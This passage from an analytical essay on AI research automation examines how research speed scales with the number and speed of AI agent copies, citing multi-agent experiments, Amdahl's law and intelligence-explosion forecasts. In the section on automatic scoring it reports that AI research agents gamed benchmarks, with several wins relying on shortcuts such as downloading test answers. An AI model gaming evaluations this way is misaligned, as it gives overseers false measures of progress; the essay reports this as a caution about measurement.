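AI research probably involves longer waits than office work because researchers have to train models to test their ideas. But Forethought already uses α to account for scarce experiment compute, so also deducting the time spent waiting for experiments would count some of the same loss twice.

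Faster copies can still change how researchers use their experiments. OpenAI says its researchers commonly start a batch of experiments in the evening and review the results the next morning. It expects the faster service to let them get through several rounds in a working day. They could then use the results of each round to plan the next, which they can't do within a single overnight batch. However, OpenAI was advertising the service and gave no measurements, and the service wouldn't shorten a training run that takes all night.

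### The price of speed in 2026

Companies now sell access to models that generate tokens at close to the fast end of Dean's range, though these models are smaller than the one Dean assumed. Willison (2026) noted in February that OpenAI was promising 1,000 tokens a second for a new coding model. In May, VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026) reported that Kimi K2.6, which has a tenth as many parameters as Dean's model, had reached 981 tokens a second, 6.7 times as fast as the fastest GPU-based service.

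Cerebras gets this speed from unusual hardware. Er explains that GPUs lose time repeatedly moving the model out of separate memory. A Cerebras chip is the size of a whole silicon wafer and keeps its part of the model in 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory. That is too little for a large model, which has to be split across many wafers.

By October, running a model faster no longer required special chips. Harris (2026), in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, describes a service that runs on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs and produces tokens up to eight times as fast as the standard one. A company with ordinary GPUs can therefore switch some of them from running many slow copies to running fewer fast ones without buying new hardware.

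OpenAI's prices give a second way to calculate the break-even exponent. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists the Ultrafast version of GPT-6 Astra at six times the standard price per token. An Ultrafast copy uses eight times as many tokens an hour, so running it costs as much as running 48 standard copies. The two options break even when 48^λ = 8, which gives a λ of 0.54. The Fast service costs twice the standard price, and *Fast mode for API Customers* lists its speed as up to 2.5 times the standard for GPT-5.6 Sol.

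| Service | Speed | Price per token | Break-even λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2.5 times | 2 times | 0.57 |
| Ultrafast | 8 times | 6 times | 0.54 |
| Ultrafast, introductory price for GPT-6.2 | 8 times (assumed) | 3 times | 0.65 |

(The introductory price ends on February 28, 2027, and then rises to six times the standard rate.)

A customer whose λ is below the figure in the last column gets more thinking work per dollar from the faster service. The first two values are close to the 0.56 from Dean's hardware estimate, but some of that must be luck, because prices include profit and a company that owns its chips pays only the real cost of speed. If OpenAI earns a larger margin on its faster services, the true break-even exponents are higher, and speed is the better choice over a wider range of λ. Waiting lowers the break-even exponents. With the same 12% of time lost to other things, the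 Ultrafast figure falls from 0.54 to about 0.45.

### The slow corporations

These calculations compare amounts of thinking work, but they don't show how much faster research would go if everyone thought much faster. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), Greenblatt, with help from Lifland, approached that question in reverse, asking how badly a company would do if its researchers had much less time.

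| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | All at today's median | Today's mixture | All among the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

All three companies use the same total compute. AutomatedCorp's AI researchers work fifty times as fast as people, so they have fifty years to think in each calendar year. Greenblatt expected SlowCorp to achieve no more in its week than NormalCorp would in about a tenth of its year. If so, the step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp should also speed up progress at least tenfold, and Greenblatt's best guess was twentyfold. Readers who think automation would barely speed up research have to explain why SlowCorp would do nearly as well as NormalCorp, or why the two steps differ.

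Greenblatt argues for treating the steps alike by imagining aliens who think at one-fiftieth of human speed. If the aliens ran the same thought experiment, their step up to AutomatedCorp would resemble our step up from SlowCorp. Unless the human pace is special, we have no more reason than the aliens to expect the benefits of speed to run out just above our own pace.

The number of researchers matters much less than their speed in this comparison. To allow for a penalty that gets worse in larger teams, Greenblatt made the workforce only five times smaller in the step down but fifty times larger in the step up. That implies a λ of 0.7 for the step down and 0.3 for the step up, so each change in numbers counts as a factor of about 3. With Forethought's α of 0.5, the extra speed makes research 7.1 times as fast and the extra copies make it 1.8 times as fast, for a combined factor of about 13.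 To reach Greenblatt's 20, better researchers would have to add another factor of 1.6.

In the discussion of the post, one commenter objected that SlowCorp would fail for an irrelevant reason. It has 625,000 chips per researcher, and today's methods of developing AI aren't designed for anything near that ratio. A company that had always worked under such conditions would have automated more of its experiments and designed training runs that finish in a day. It would still be slower than NormalCorp, but nobody knows by how much. This is a serious problem for an argument from intuition, because people can't picture the version of SlowCorp that would make the comparison fair.

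Another objection was that progress depends on the number of experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Research compute has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012, but the largest runs have grown too, so the number of experiments near that size may have changed little. Extra thinking would then help less than the thought experiment suggests. Greenblatt replied that AutomatedCorp could train a smaller final model, in a run perhaps a thousandth the size of the largest possible one, and test its ideas near that size. Greenblatt estimated that this would set AutomatedCorp back by a little over four years of algorithmic progress. This works only if ideas tested on smaller models are good enough to build on, and another commenter pointed out that many such ideas fail at larger scale.

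Another commenter raised the parallelization penalty, arguing that a tenfold speedup seemed likelier than a twentyfold one because a thousand research groups might find the same 20 insights fifty times over. Greenblatt replied, in the comment about the exponent of 0.4, that the AI researchers would also work fifty times as fast. Duplication can't take away that gain. Even if the additional copies contributed nothing, AutomatedCorp's research would be about seven times as fast, using Forethought's α.

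## Do AI copies get in each other's way less than people do?

Most evidence about λ comes from human researchers and programmers, but forecasters need a value for AI copies. The value could be higher because copies avoid some of the problems that slow down a growing human field, or lower because they think more alike than people do. Researchers have begun to experiment with teams of AI agents, but most have tried only small teams.

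### Salaries, quality and onboarding

Davidson defended a mild penalty by arguing that economists' estimates partly reflect rising salaries and falling researcher quality. As a made-up example, suppose the true λ is 0.7, and doubling the budget raises salaries by 20% and brings in recruits who are 70% as productive as the existing staff. The field then has 67% more people and 47% more effective labour, and research speeds up by 31%. Comparing this speedup with the doubled budget gives an exponent of only 0.39. Comparing it with the number of people gives 0.52, because a headcount removes the effect of salaries but not the drop in quality.

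Neither effect applies to AI copies. In the example, the two effects lower the measured exponent by 45%. If they had lowered the economists' average of 0.2 by the same proportion, the true value would be 0.36, still far below the 0.7 in Davidson's 2023 model.

Copies also need no onboarding. Trammell points out that new copies can start with the same weights and context as existing ones and can share code and experiment logs, whereas people need years of education. This could produce a large one-time improvement in how well researchers work in parallel. It would also remove one cause of Brooks's law, since nobody would have to stop programming to teach a newcomer. Copies can inspect each other's work in more detail than people can. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to work in teams where every agent can read the full record of what any teammate has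 done.

But reading those records still takes time. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that the number of tokens a team used grew with the square of the number of agents, as it would if every agent read everything the others wrote. At that rate, a team of 16 would use 256 times as many tokens as a single agent, or 16 times as many per member.

### A hundred Einsteins

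The main argument for a harsher penalty is that copies of one model share blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. The hundredth copy, however brilliant, would add little if it had the same ideas as the other 99.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu et al.) reports an example of this. Teams of nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents worked on an open AI safety problem, how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The agents worked in separate environments but shared code and posted their findings on a forum. Each agent in one team started with a different research direction, while those in the other team chose their own.

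Wen and colleagues sorted every idea into one of eleven families of methods and found that the agents who chose their own directions quickly converged on a few approaches. The team with assigned directions kept more variety, made faster progress and reached a better final result. In five days and 800 agent-hours, at a cost of about $18,000, the agents closed 97% of the performance gap between the weak and strong models. Two human researchers had closed 23% in seven days by tuning existing methods. Both teams of agents had nine members, so the experiment does not provide an estimate of λ, but it shows that a manager can prevent some of the duplication by telling copies to try different things.

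Using several different models may help less than one would hope. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that different language models give similar answers to open-ended questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared many models and found that, on one dataset, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Errors were more alike when the models came from the same company and when both were more accurate. A company that relies on its best models may therefore get less variety as they improve.

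It is unclear how much less varied AI copies' answers are than people's. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) confirmed that newer models' answers are no more varied than older models' by the original measure, but did not compare them with answers from a matched group of humans. It also found that rewording the prompt reliably produces more varied answers, though perhaps worse ones. Trammell expects the disadvantage to be temporary, because developers can alter neural networks far more easily than human brains and could eventually make teams of copies more varied than teams of people.

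Similar thinking costs more as the number of copies grows. Suppose N copies each predict which experiment will work best, and a company averages their predictions. If c is the correlation between any two copies' errors, a standard formula in statistics gives the number of fully independent advisers they are worth:

independent advisers = N / (1 + (N − 1) × c)

With c at 0.1, ten copies are worth 5.3 independent advisers, a hundred are worth 9.2, and no number of copies is worth more than ten. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) found a similar pattern when agents voted on or debated an answer. Adding identical agents soon stopped helping, and two agents chosen to be as different as possible beat 16 identical ones.

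Kokotajlo and Lifland accounted for the similarity between copies with a discount that doesn't depend on the number of copies. For tasks like these, the discount should grow with that number. But the formula applies when all the copies answer the same question, and a company can avoid much of the loss by giving them different questions.

### Independent attempts and shared results

The simplest way to use many agents is to give them all the same problem and keep the best answer. This needs no coordination, but no attempt can build on another. It works well when success is rare. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, ten attempts have a 9.6% chance and a hundred have a 63% chance. After a few hundred, there is little left to gain.

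In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in machine learning research. They tested agents running on Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro on 30 past competitions from Kaggle, where people compete to build the most accurate models. Each agent had its own GPU. In the main version, the agents shared a pool of solutions, and whenever an agent became free, a central program gave it one solution to improve or two to combine. In another version, eight agents started from scratch on every attempt and didn't see each other's work. The table shows the average percentage of human competitors that each set-up beat.

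| Set-up | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| Four agents sharing solutions | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| Eight agents sharing solutions | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Eight agents working independently | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |

The independent agents improved quickly at first but soon stopped improving. After 72 hours, they were less than two points ahead of a single agent that could build on its own earlier solutions. Eight agents that shared their solutions were 12.5 points ahead of the single agent.

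Four agents that shared solutions did as well in 3 hours as one agent did in 24, an eightfold speedup that implies a λ of 1.5. Hambardzumyan and colleagues suggest that a single agent gets stuck improving a mediocre solution, while a group keeps a wider range of solutions to work from. The best use of 192 GPU-hours under their fitted formula is to run ten agents for 19 hours rather than one for eight days.

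Going from four agents to eight added much less. Based on interpolation between the scores in the table, eight agents were about 1.5 times as fast as four early on (a λ of 0.6) and 1.1 times as fast after a day (a λ of 0.2). After three days, they had no advantage. The scores have standard errors of about 3.5 points, so these last estimates are very rough. Eight agents using the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 81.5 after a day, so the original agents still had room to improve.

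*AutoScientists* (2026) also found that agents that share results can need fewer experiments. Its agents organised themselves into three teams to improve a program that trains a small language model. They reached a given score after 34 experiments, while a single agent needed 65. In another comparison, the teams found seven improvements, while the single agent found none in 100 experiments. But the two systems differed in more than the number of agents, so some of the gain may come from better organisation.

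### Dividing one task

Sharing results is easier than dividing a single task, where each agent's part has to fit with the others. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* with teams of up to four agents. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using nine models, in 260 combinations. To isolate the effect of teamwork, they gave each team about the same total budget of reasoning steps as the single agent.

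The result depended almost entirely on the task. In financial analysis, one agent could read news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations, and teams with a coordinator scored 81% higher than a single agent. In a planning task based on the game Minecraft, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Making an object in the game takes a few steps in a fixed order, and teams wasted effort by assigning one agent to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see. On software engineering tasks, teams did 2% to 15% worse. Across all tasks, teams did 0.3% worse on average.

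That average doesn't mean that λ is zero, because a team that does as well as a single agent on the same total budget may finish sooner by working in parallel. But coordination uses up much of this advantage. Kim and colleagues estimate that teams with a coordinator needed 285% more tokens than a single agent for the same performance. If four agents together must produce nearly four times as many tokens, they finish hardly any sooner than one.

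Kim and colleagues also found that teams stopped helping once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. Teams may still be useful as models improve, because AI companies want their researchers to solve problems at the limit of what their models can do, and a single agent will usually fail at those.

### How much faster do teams finish?

Estimating λ requires knowing how long teams of different sizes take to reach the same result. Besides the Kaggle experiment, three reports allow a rough calculation.

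Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes the company Cursor's early attempts to have many agents write one large program. The agents chose tasks from a shared file, and a lock stopped two of them from taking the same task. Agents held the locks too long or failed to release them, so 20 agents got through only as much work as two or three.

*ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested AI research agents on physical robots. Each agent had its own robot, wrote code to train it, and could copy successful methods from the other agents. Going from one agent to eight cut the time to teach a robot to push a block into place from about five hours to about two, and the time to teach it to insert pins into holes from more than 90 minutes to about 40. But the eight agents spent more of their time summarising each other's work and less running their robots, and the number of tokens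 needed for a success rose much faster than the time fell.

In the third report, *Avalon-M1*, Zarov and colleagues compared a team of up to nine agents with a single agent that produced as many tokens as the whole team. The single agent achieved most of the team's improvement in scores but, by their calculation, took about three times as long.

| Task | Number of agents | Speedup | Implied λ |
|---|---|---|---|
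| Writing a large program, with locks | 1 to 20 | 2 to 3 times | 0.23 to 0.37 |
| Teaching robots to push a block | 1 to 8 | 2.5 times | 0.44 |
| Teaching robots to insert pins | 1 to 8 | about 2.3 times | 0.39 |
| Twelve sets of mixed tasks | 1 to 9 | about 3 times | 0.5 |
| Kaggle competitions | 1 to 4 | 8 times | 1.5 |
| Kaggle competitions | 4 to 8 | 1.1 to 1.5 times | 0.2 to 0.6 |

Apart from the first few agents in the Kaggle experiment, these values lie between about 0.2 and 0.6. The best study of human software teams gave 0.66 to 0.80, and its fitted curve suggested about 0.9 for teams of ten. So far there is little sign that AI agents get in each other's way less than people do. The comparison is loose because no one gave human teams the same tasks, and because the human study measured how much code people wrote, while most of these experiments measured the time to reach a goal.

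The experiments also differ from AI research at a large company in ways that could bias λ in either direction. Most of the tasks took hours or days, and a short task has fewer parts to divide than a research programme does, which would make the measured λ too low. But every robot researcher had its own robot and every Kaggle agent its own GPU, so these values are comparable to Forethought's λ of 0.6 and not to its combined exponent of 0.3, which assumes that experiment compute stays fixed.

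Automatic scoring may also make the measured λ too high. Many agents can search for a high score in parallel, but a high score is not always real progress. Hambardzumyan and colleagues' system beat the best published result on 11 of 20 research tasks, but five of those 11 successes depended on shortcuts such as downloading the test answers. When Wen and colleagues tried one of their agents' best ideas on a production model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

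### Organisation and training

How much agents lose by working in parallel depends heavily on how they are organised. Cursor's agents did not improve much when Lin removed the locks. With nobody in charge, they avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. Having some agents plan the work and others carry it out solved this, and hundreds of agents could then work on the same program with few conflicts. Lin does not report how much faster they were than a smaller team.

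Work gets harder to divide well as a team grows. In *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (2026), a manager agent divided programming work among two, four or eight other agents. With eight, the agents changed more files, but the manager divided the work less carefully, and much of the extra activity did not lead to progress. Small jobs may not be worth dividing. A team of four took 15% longer than a single agent on a job that the single agent could complete perfectly.

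Limiting what agents have to read can help them work together in larger numbers. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) describes a system in which agents publish short messages and build on each other's findings without being assigned tasks. Its performance kept rising up to 128 agents, while other systems levelled off or got worse because their agents had to read more and more. An agent's failure did no harm, since no other agent was waiting for its work. The experiment used a small model that often failed, which left a lot for extra agents to improve.

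Developers can also train models to work together. Zarov and colleagues rewarded every agent in a team for the team's overall result and set a time limit to encourage parallel work. After this training, teams of nine beat a single agent on 12 of 16 benchmarks, although they did not help with coding. Two other models without the training did worse on 12 of the 16 in the same kind of team. During training, the agents began to appoint team leaders and review each other's work more often.

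This makes it risky to use today's values of λ in a forecast. By the time a company fully automates its research, its models may be much better at working together than the agents in these experiments. More research would help. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) notes that few studies of software development have examined the number of agents, coordination overhead and performance together.

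### Hundreds and thousands of agents

AI companies have used far more agents than most researchers have tested. Cursor had hundreds of agents work on a web browser for almost a week, and they wrote over a million lines of code. But the number of lines is a poor measure of progress, and Lin does not compare the result with what 50 or 100 agents could have done.

Anthropic has come closer to a proper test. According to Zarov and colleagues, it gave teams of one to a hundred Claude Opus 5.5 agents tasks lasting 24 hours, and scores rose with team size, with diminishing returns. On one kind of task, proving mathematical statements in a form that a computer can check, the hundred agents organised themselves into a leader, about a dozen deputies and the rest. The diminishing returns support a λ below 1 over a wider range of team sizes than the other experiments do, but converting scores into an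 exponent requires knowing how long a smaller team would have needed to reach the same score.

The largest deployment was OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science (September 2026), in *Why would you ruin your career?*, reported that about 10,000 agents found the solution in 88 hours. Zarov and colleagues add that the agents in this group could message each other. They also report that OpenAI's researchers chose which version of the problem each group worked on, moved agents between problems and passed insights between groups. The result shows that a company can make use of thousands of agents on a single hard problem, at least with people directing them.

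This result is not enough to estimate λ, because OpenAI never tried the problem with a single agent, and Zarov and colleagues report no comparison with other team sizes. A single agent would have needed a hundred years to find the proof if λ was 1, a year if it was 0.5, and about two months if it was 0.3.

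## Does one exponent hold from hundreds of researchers to millions?

OpenAI's 10,000 agents were few compared with the workforces that forecasters imagine. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that one leading company's chips could do the work of at least two million top researchers, if AI systems match experts without costing more to run than today's models. They divide the roughly 10 trillion tokens that OpenAI can generate in a day by 500,000, the number a model produces on a task that would take a human researcher about a day. The result is 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies now employ, though the estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

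The evidence about λ comes from much smaller changes. Bloom and colleagues measured a 23-fold rise in US research effort over about seventy years, and most experiments with AI agents compare one agent with ten or so. AI research has grown faster than science as a whole. A commenter on Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* estimated that the labour going into leading AI research has varied by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, or perhaps a hundredfold after allowing for quality and parallelization penalties. Those figures imply a λ of 0.5 to 0.67, but the commenter assumed a penalty and did not measure one. The growth also took years, during which researchers improved the tools they use to work together.

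The power law sets no upper limit on research speed as the number of researchers grows. With λ at 0.6, about 74 million times as many researchers would do a year's research in ten minutes. Chan and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their own equations, which imply that infinite labour would produce infinite progress in a finite time. They say this can't happen, because researchers must solve some problems in order and hardware can run only so fast.

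### A ceiling on useful researchers

Trammell examined this problem in a July 2026 Epoch AI report and an accompanying paper, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*. Standard growth models assume that every doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion. But researchers need ways to divide a problem, coordinate their work and combine the results, which Trammell calls "parallelization technology". Useful research effort then depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for using them all at once.

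A simplified version of the rule is

research speed = (the smaller of N and M)^λ

Here M is the largest team that can work productively with current methods, as a multiple of the starting team. Suppose λ is 0.6 and M is 100. A hundred times as many researchers make research 16 times as fast, as under the power law. A thousand times as many would make it 63 times as fast under the power law. With the ceiling, the speedup stays at 16, and nine tenths of the researchers add nothing until the company finds a better way to organise them.

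The ceiling comes from today's tools, not directly from physics. In Trammell's robot factory, an accurate simulator of the production line would let engineers test many changes at once instead of one after another. With better robots, they might also be able to rebuild the whole factory much faster.

AI researchers can't try every possible model at once, so they have to choose which experiments to run, and they choose better after seeing earlier results. Even if each parameter of a 10-trillion-parameter model were a single bit, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models. Trammell calculates that light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross a structure that stored them all with today's technology.

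Each experiment also has what Trammell calls serial depth, a chain of computations that must happen in order and that only better technology, such as faster chips, can shorten. The longest chains are in the training runs of leading models, which Chan and colleagues say can take three months or more. If each new generation of AI needs a three-month run that can't start until the last one ends, a company can train at most four generations a year, no matter how many researchers it has. It could partly get around this limit by improving the same model repeatedly after its main training run, or by finding algorithms that need less training.

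The other limit is coordination. A million AI researchers are useful only if they come up with different plans, learn from each other's results and spread out across the promising directions. Trammell cites Anthropic's agent teams as an example of technology that raises this limit. *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a reader's post about Trammell's work, suggests that future models could remove most of the limit by sharing their internal states instead of writing to each other. Serial depth would then be the main obstacle. This is speculation about systems that don't exist yet, but it is a reason to think that a limit measured with today's agents might not last.

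### How fast the ceiling has to rise

AI researchers could also work on raising the ceiling, so whether an intelligence explosion happens depends on how quickly they succeed. Trammell describes three cases. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the standard models are right. If it improves more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than the technological frontier advances, progress still accelerates, though less sharply. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

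The simplified rule allows a rough calculation of the thresholds. Suppose each doubling of software doubles the number of AI researchers, and there are already more of them than the ceiling allows. The speed of research then depends on the ceiling. If M grows in proportion to A^k, where A is the level of software, the Jones equation becomes

growth rate of A = constant × A^(kλ − β)

Progress accelerates only if k exceeds β/λ, which equals 1/r. With Forethought's r of 1.2, k must exceed 0.83, so each doubling of software has to raise the ceiling by more than 78%.

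| Rise in the ceiling with each doubling of software | Progress when r is 1.2 |
|---|---|
| 100% or more | Accelerates at least as strongly as in the standard model |
| Between 78% and 100% | Accelerates more slowly |
| 78% | Grows at a steady exponential rate |
| Less than 78% | Slows down |

This condition is demanding because the company has to improve its coordination methods almost as fast as its workforce grows. A higher r makes it easier to meet. With an r of 2, a rise of 41% per doubling would be enough.

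The ceiling also means that forecasters can no longer infer from a historical estimate of r above 1 that software progress will keep accelerating on fixed compute, though an r below 1 still implies that it will not.

Chan and colleagues' forecast shows how much could depend on whether one exponent holds across this range. They use a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, averaged from estimates in Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). With these values, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings of software, or roughly a year and a half, by which time the workforce has grown about 360-fold. The extra labour alone would make progress 3,800 times as fast, but ideas also become harder to find, which reduces the speedup to tenfold.

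Suppose the company can use only a hundred times its original workforce and never raises that limit. Progress would reach six times its starting speed when the workforce hit the limit, then slow down as ideas kept getting harder to find. By the end of the 8.5 doublings, it would be only 1.6 times as fast as at the start. Nobody has measured where the limit is, so this is not a forecast. But a tenfold acceleration depends on researchers remaining useful well beyond the range of the data.

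### Amdahl's law

Computer engineers have long used a similar rule to estimate the benefit of adding processors. Amdahl's law, from 1967, limits the total speedup when part of a job can't go any faster. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies it to scientific research:

speedup = 1 / (1 − f + f/S)

Here f is the share of the work that AI can speed up and S is how many times faster that part becomes. If AI makes 40% of the work go 90 times as fast, the whole job goes only 65% faster. However large S is, the speedup can't exceed 1/(1 − f), so if a tenth of the work can't go any faster, the whole job can go at most ten times as fast.

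To compare this with the power law, suppose a tenth of the work is sequential and researchers can divide the rest perfectly, so S equals the number of researchers.

| Researchers, as a multiple of the starting team | Power law, λ = 0.6 | Power law with a ceiling at 100 | Amdahl's law, 10% sequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 5.3 |
| 23 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 7.2 |
| 100 | 16 | 16 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 63 | 16 | 9.9 |
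| 1,000,000 | 4,000 | 16 | 10 |

The three rules differ by only about 10% for a 23-fold increase, the size of the one in the US data, but by a factor of 400 for a millionfold increase. Data from ordinary growth in research could fit all three reasonably well, so a good fit is little reason to trust the power law at much larger scales. The uncertain fall in λ among the larger GitHub teams that Gote and colleagues studied hints at a limit.

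Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) contrasts it with Gustafson's law (1988), which assumes that people use extra processors to take on a larger problem instead of finishing the old one sooner. A company with more AI researchers could similarly test more ideas in each round of experiments. The round would take just as long, but the company would learn more from it.

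### Does AI 2027 bet against Amdahl's law?

One critic called AI 2027 "a bet against Amdahl's law". Kokotajlo and Lifland's multipliers for AI research speed rise from 5 for a superhuman coder to 2,000 for artificial superintelligence. Under Amdahl's law, a 2,000-fold speedup is possible only if at most 0.05% of the original work stays at its old speed. But AI companies do many things to improve their models, including cleaning data, designing evaluations and managing training runs. If AI did not speed up activities that make up 1% of the work, the overall speedup could not exceed 100.

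Kokotajlo and Lifland had anticipated the objection, and they reply that the speed of today's tasks doesn't limit the speed of progress, because a company can also choose better tasks. Suppose researchers spend half their time carrying out experiments, and AI can't speed that up. Under Amdahl's law, they can work at most twice as fast. But if AI also picks experiments that are three times as valuable, the company could make progress up to six times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland think AI could eventually become far better than people at choosing experiments. They also expect AI-generated data to reduce the need to collect data from humans, a commonly cited bottleneck.

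The critic answered that this works only if progress is the number of experiments a company runs multiplied by their quality. Some activities might hold up progress no matter which experiments the company chose. Choosing experiments well is an advanced skill, and AI systems might acquire it only after they had automated much of the easier work.

Defenders of the forecast argued that, by its definitions, a superhuman AI researcher can do the whole job, so no important part is left to slower humans. They added that if some task gains nothing from extra copies, each copy can still do it thirty times as fast. In *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, the critic admitted misreading what "superhuman AI researcher" meant. The critic still found the highest speedups hard to accept, but said this might be a failure of intuition.

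This settles less than it seems to, because it moves the difficulty to an earlier stage. Until AI can do every part of the job, the remaining human tasks do limit progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives how tight that limit is when a company has unlimited computing power:

maximum research capacity = L / (1 − a)^(1/(1 − σ))

L is the amount of human labour, a is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ (sigma) describes how easily work on some tasks can make up for a shortage on others. If σ is 0, nothing can make up for a shortage, and the limit is the same as under Amdahl's law. Automating 90% of tasks then raises capacity at most tenfold, because the humans can all concentrate on the remaining tenth. If σ is 0.5, the same automation raises capacity at most a hundredfold. In both cases the limit disappears as AI takes over the last tasks.

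How long a company stays under that limit depends on the pace of automation. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over tasks quickly enough. Their model includes hardware and the wider economy as well as software. Chan and colleagues cite this result and add that there is no good evidence on which tasks will be hardest to automate.

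Neither defence of AI 2027 answers Trammell's objection, which applies even after AI can do every task. Some experiments would still depend on the results of earlier ones, and a million copies would still have to coordinate. But most of the later acceleration in AI 2027 comes from AI systems that think faster and choose better experiments, and a limit on the number of useful copies wouldn't remove those gains.

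### The case for extending the power law

Trammell concedes that a ceiling has probably seldom been the main limit on research. Methods for working in parallel have usually improved fast enough that fields lacked researchers rather than ways to use them. Automation could raise the ceiling sharply, because AI copies are easier to coordinate than people. But a fast-growing workforce could still reach the new ceiling.

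Davidson gave a different defence of the power law in an online discussion of Forethought's model. He agreed that it would be extremely unrealistic to expect constant gains from each doubling of literal copies, however many there were, but argued that most of the "copies" in the model's later stages represent AI systems that have become more capable.

Davidson illustrated the conversion with made-up numbers. Suppose making researchers one standard deviation more productive speeds up progress by a factor of 1.5, and tripling their number does the same. The model then counts each such improvement in ability as a tripling of the workforce. A genius who makes progress ten times as fast would count as a roughly 500-fold increase in researchers. In reality, perhaps no number of average researchers could match the genius. The model therefore exaggerates what copies can do, but it also represents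 greater ability as more copies, which could never replace it. Davidson hopes the two errors roughly cancel out.

This is a reasonable defence of the total speedup in Forethought's model, provided that ability keeps improving and that the exchange rate between ability and copies is about right. The exchange rate is very uncertain. Davidson's median assumptions implied that a tenfold increase in effective training compute would improve ability enough to make researchers' progress four times as fast. A check based partly on the AI 2027 survey gave only 2.2 times. Davidson took the gap as a sign that he might have given ability too much weight.

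The defence doesn't cover increases in the number of literal copies. Forethought assumes thirty copies of each researcher in its first jump. That is not much larger than the 23-fold rise in the US data, but it happens at once instead of over seventy years. Later software improvements can make AI systems cheaper to run as well as more capable, and the lower cost allows more literal copies. Buying more chips also adds copies, so a ceiling matters to a company with more compute than its rivals.

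Human data may also exaggerate the value of AI copies at very large scales, because adding people, unlike adding copies, raises the chance of including someone exceptional. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest that a thousand or a million Earths would contain someone with perhaps ten times the research taste of today's best researchers.

If there is a limit to how many copies of an AI researcher can usefully work in parallel, a company can partly avoid it by running fewer copies faster. This helps more when the limit comes from coordination than when it comes from steps that must happen in sequence, because faster thinking doesn't shorten a training run.

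Formulas with a fixed ceiling can be misleading too. Forethought's article on compute bottlenecks describes one in which even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress only about 30 times as fast, because experiment compute stays the same. The commenter who estimated the growth of AI labour replied by imagining AI companies with their present staff but only one person with an abacus to do all their computing. Someone in that world who applied the same kind of formula could conclude that modern chips would make AI progress only about four times as fast. Both the power law and a fixed ceiling become unreliable far from the conditions in which researchers estimated them. Trammell's model allows the ceiling to move, but forecasters then have another unknown to estimate.

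### Looking for the ceiling

Trammell's proposed experiment with larger and larger groups of AI agents could also reveal a ceiling. The agents could work on, for example, the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR (2026) considers such contests useful for measuring AI research because the tasks resemble real work at AI companies and people's past improvements provide a standard of comparison.

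If the power law holds, each doubling of the number of agents should speed up progress by about the same factor. If there is a ceiling, the gains should shrink towards zero as extra agents mostly repeat each other's work or spend their time coordinating. Researchers could then improve the agents' tools for working together and rerun the test to see how far the ceiling moved, which matters more for an intelligence explosion than where it was at first.

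Trammell's paper also suggests studying past improvements to NanoGPT. Suppose one change cuts training time by 10% and another cuts it by 20%, and each works equally well without the other. Two teams could have found them at the same time. But if the second change helps only after someone has made the first, researchers probably had to find them in order. Many such dependencies would suggest a low limit on how much even a very large group of agents could speed up research.

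Both studies would probably miss some of the serial depth in research on leading models. Small models train quickly, so agents can run many rounds of experiments in a day. A company that has to test ideas in runs lasting weeks or months would get far fewer rounds, and might reach its ceiling with a smaller team than the NanoGPT results suggested.

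## How far does the exponent narrow or widen the gap between leader and follower?

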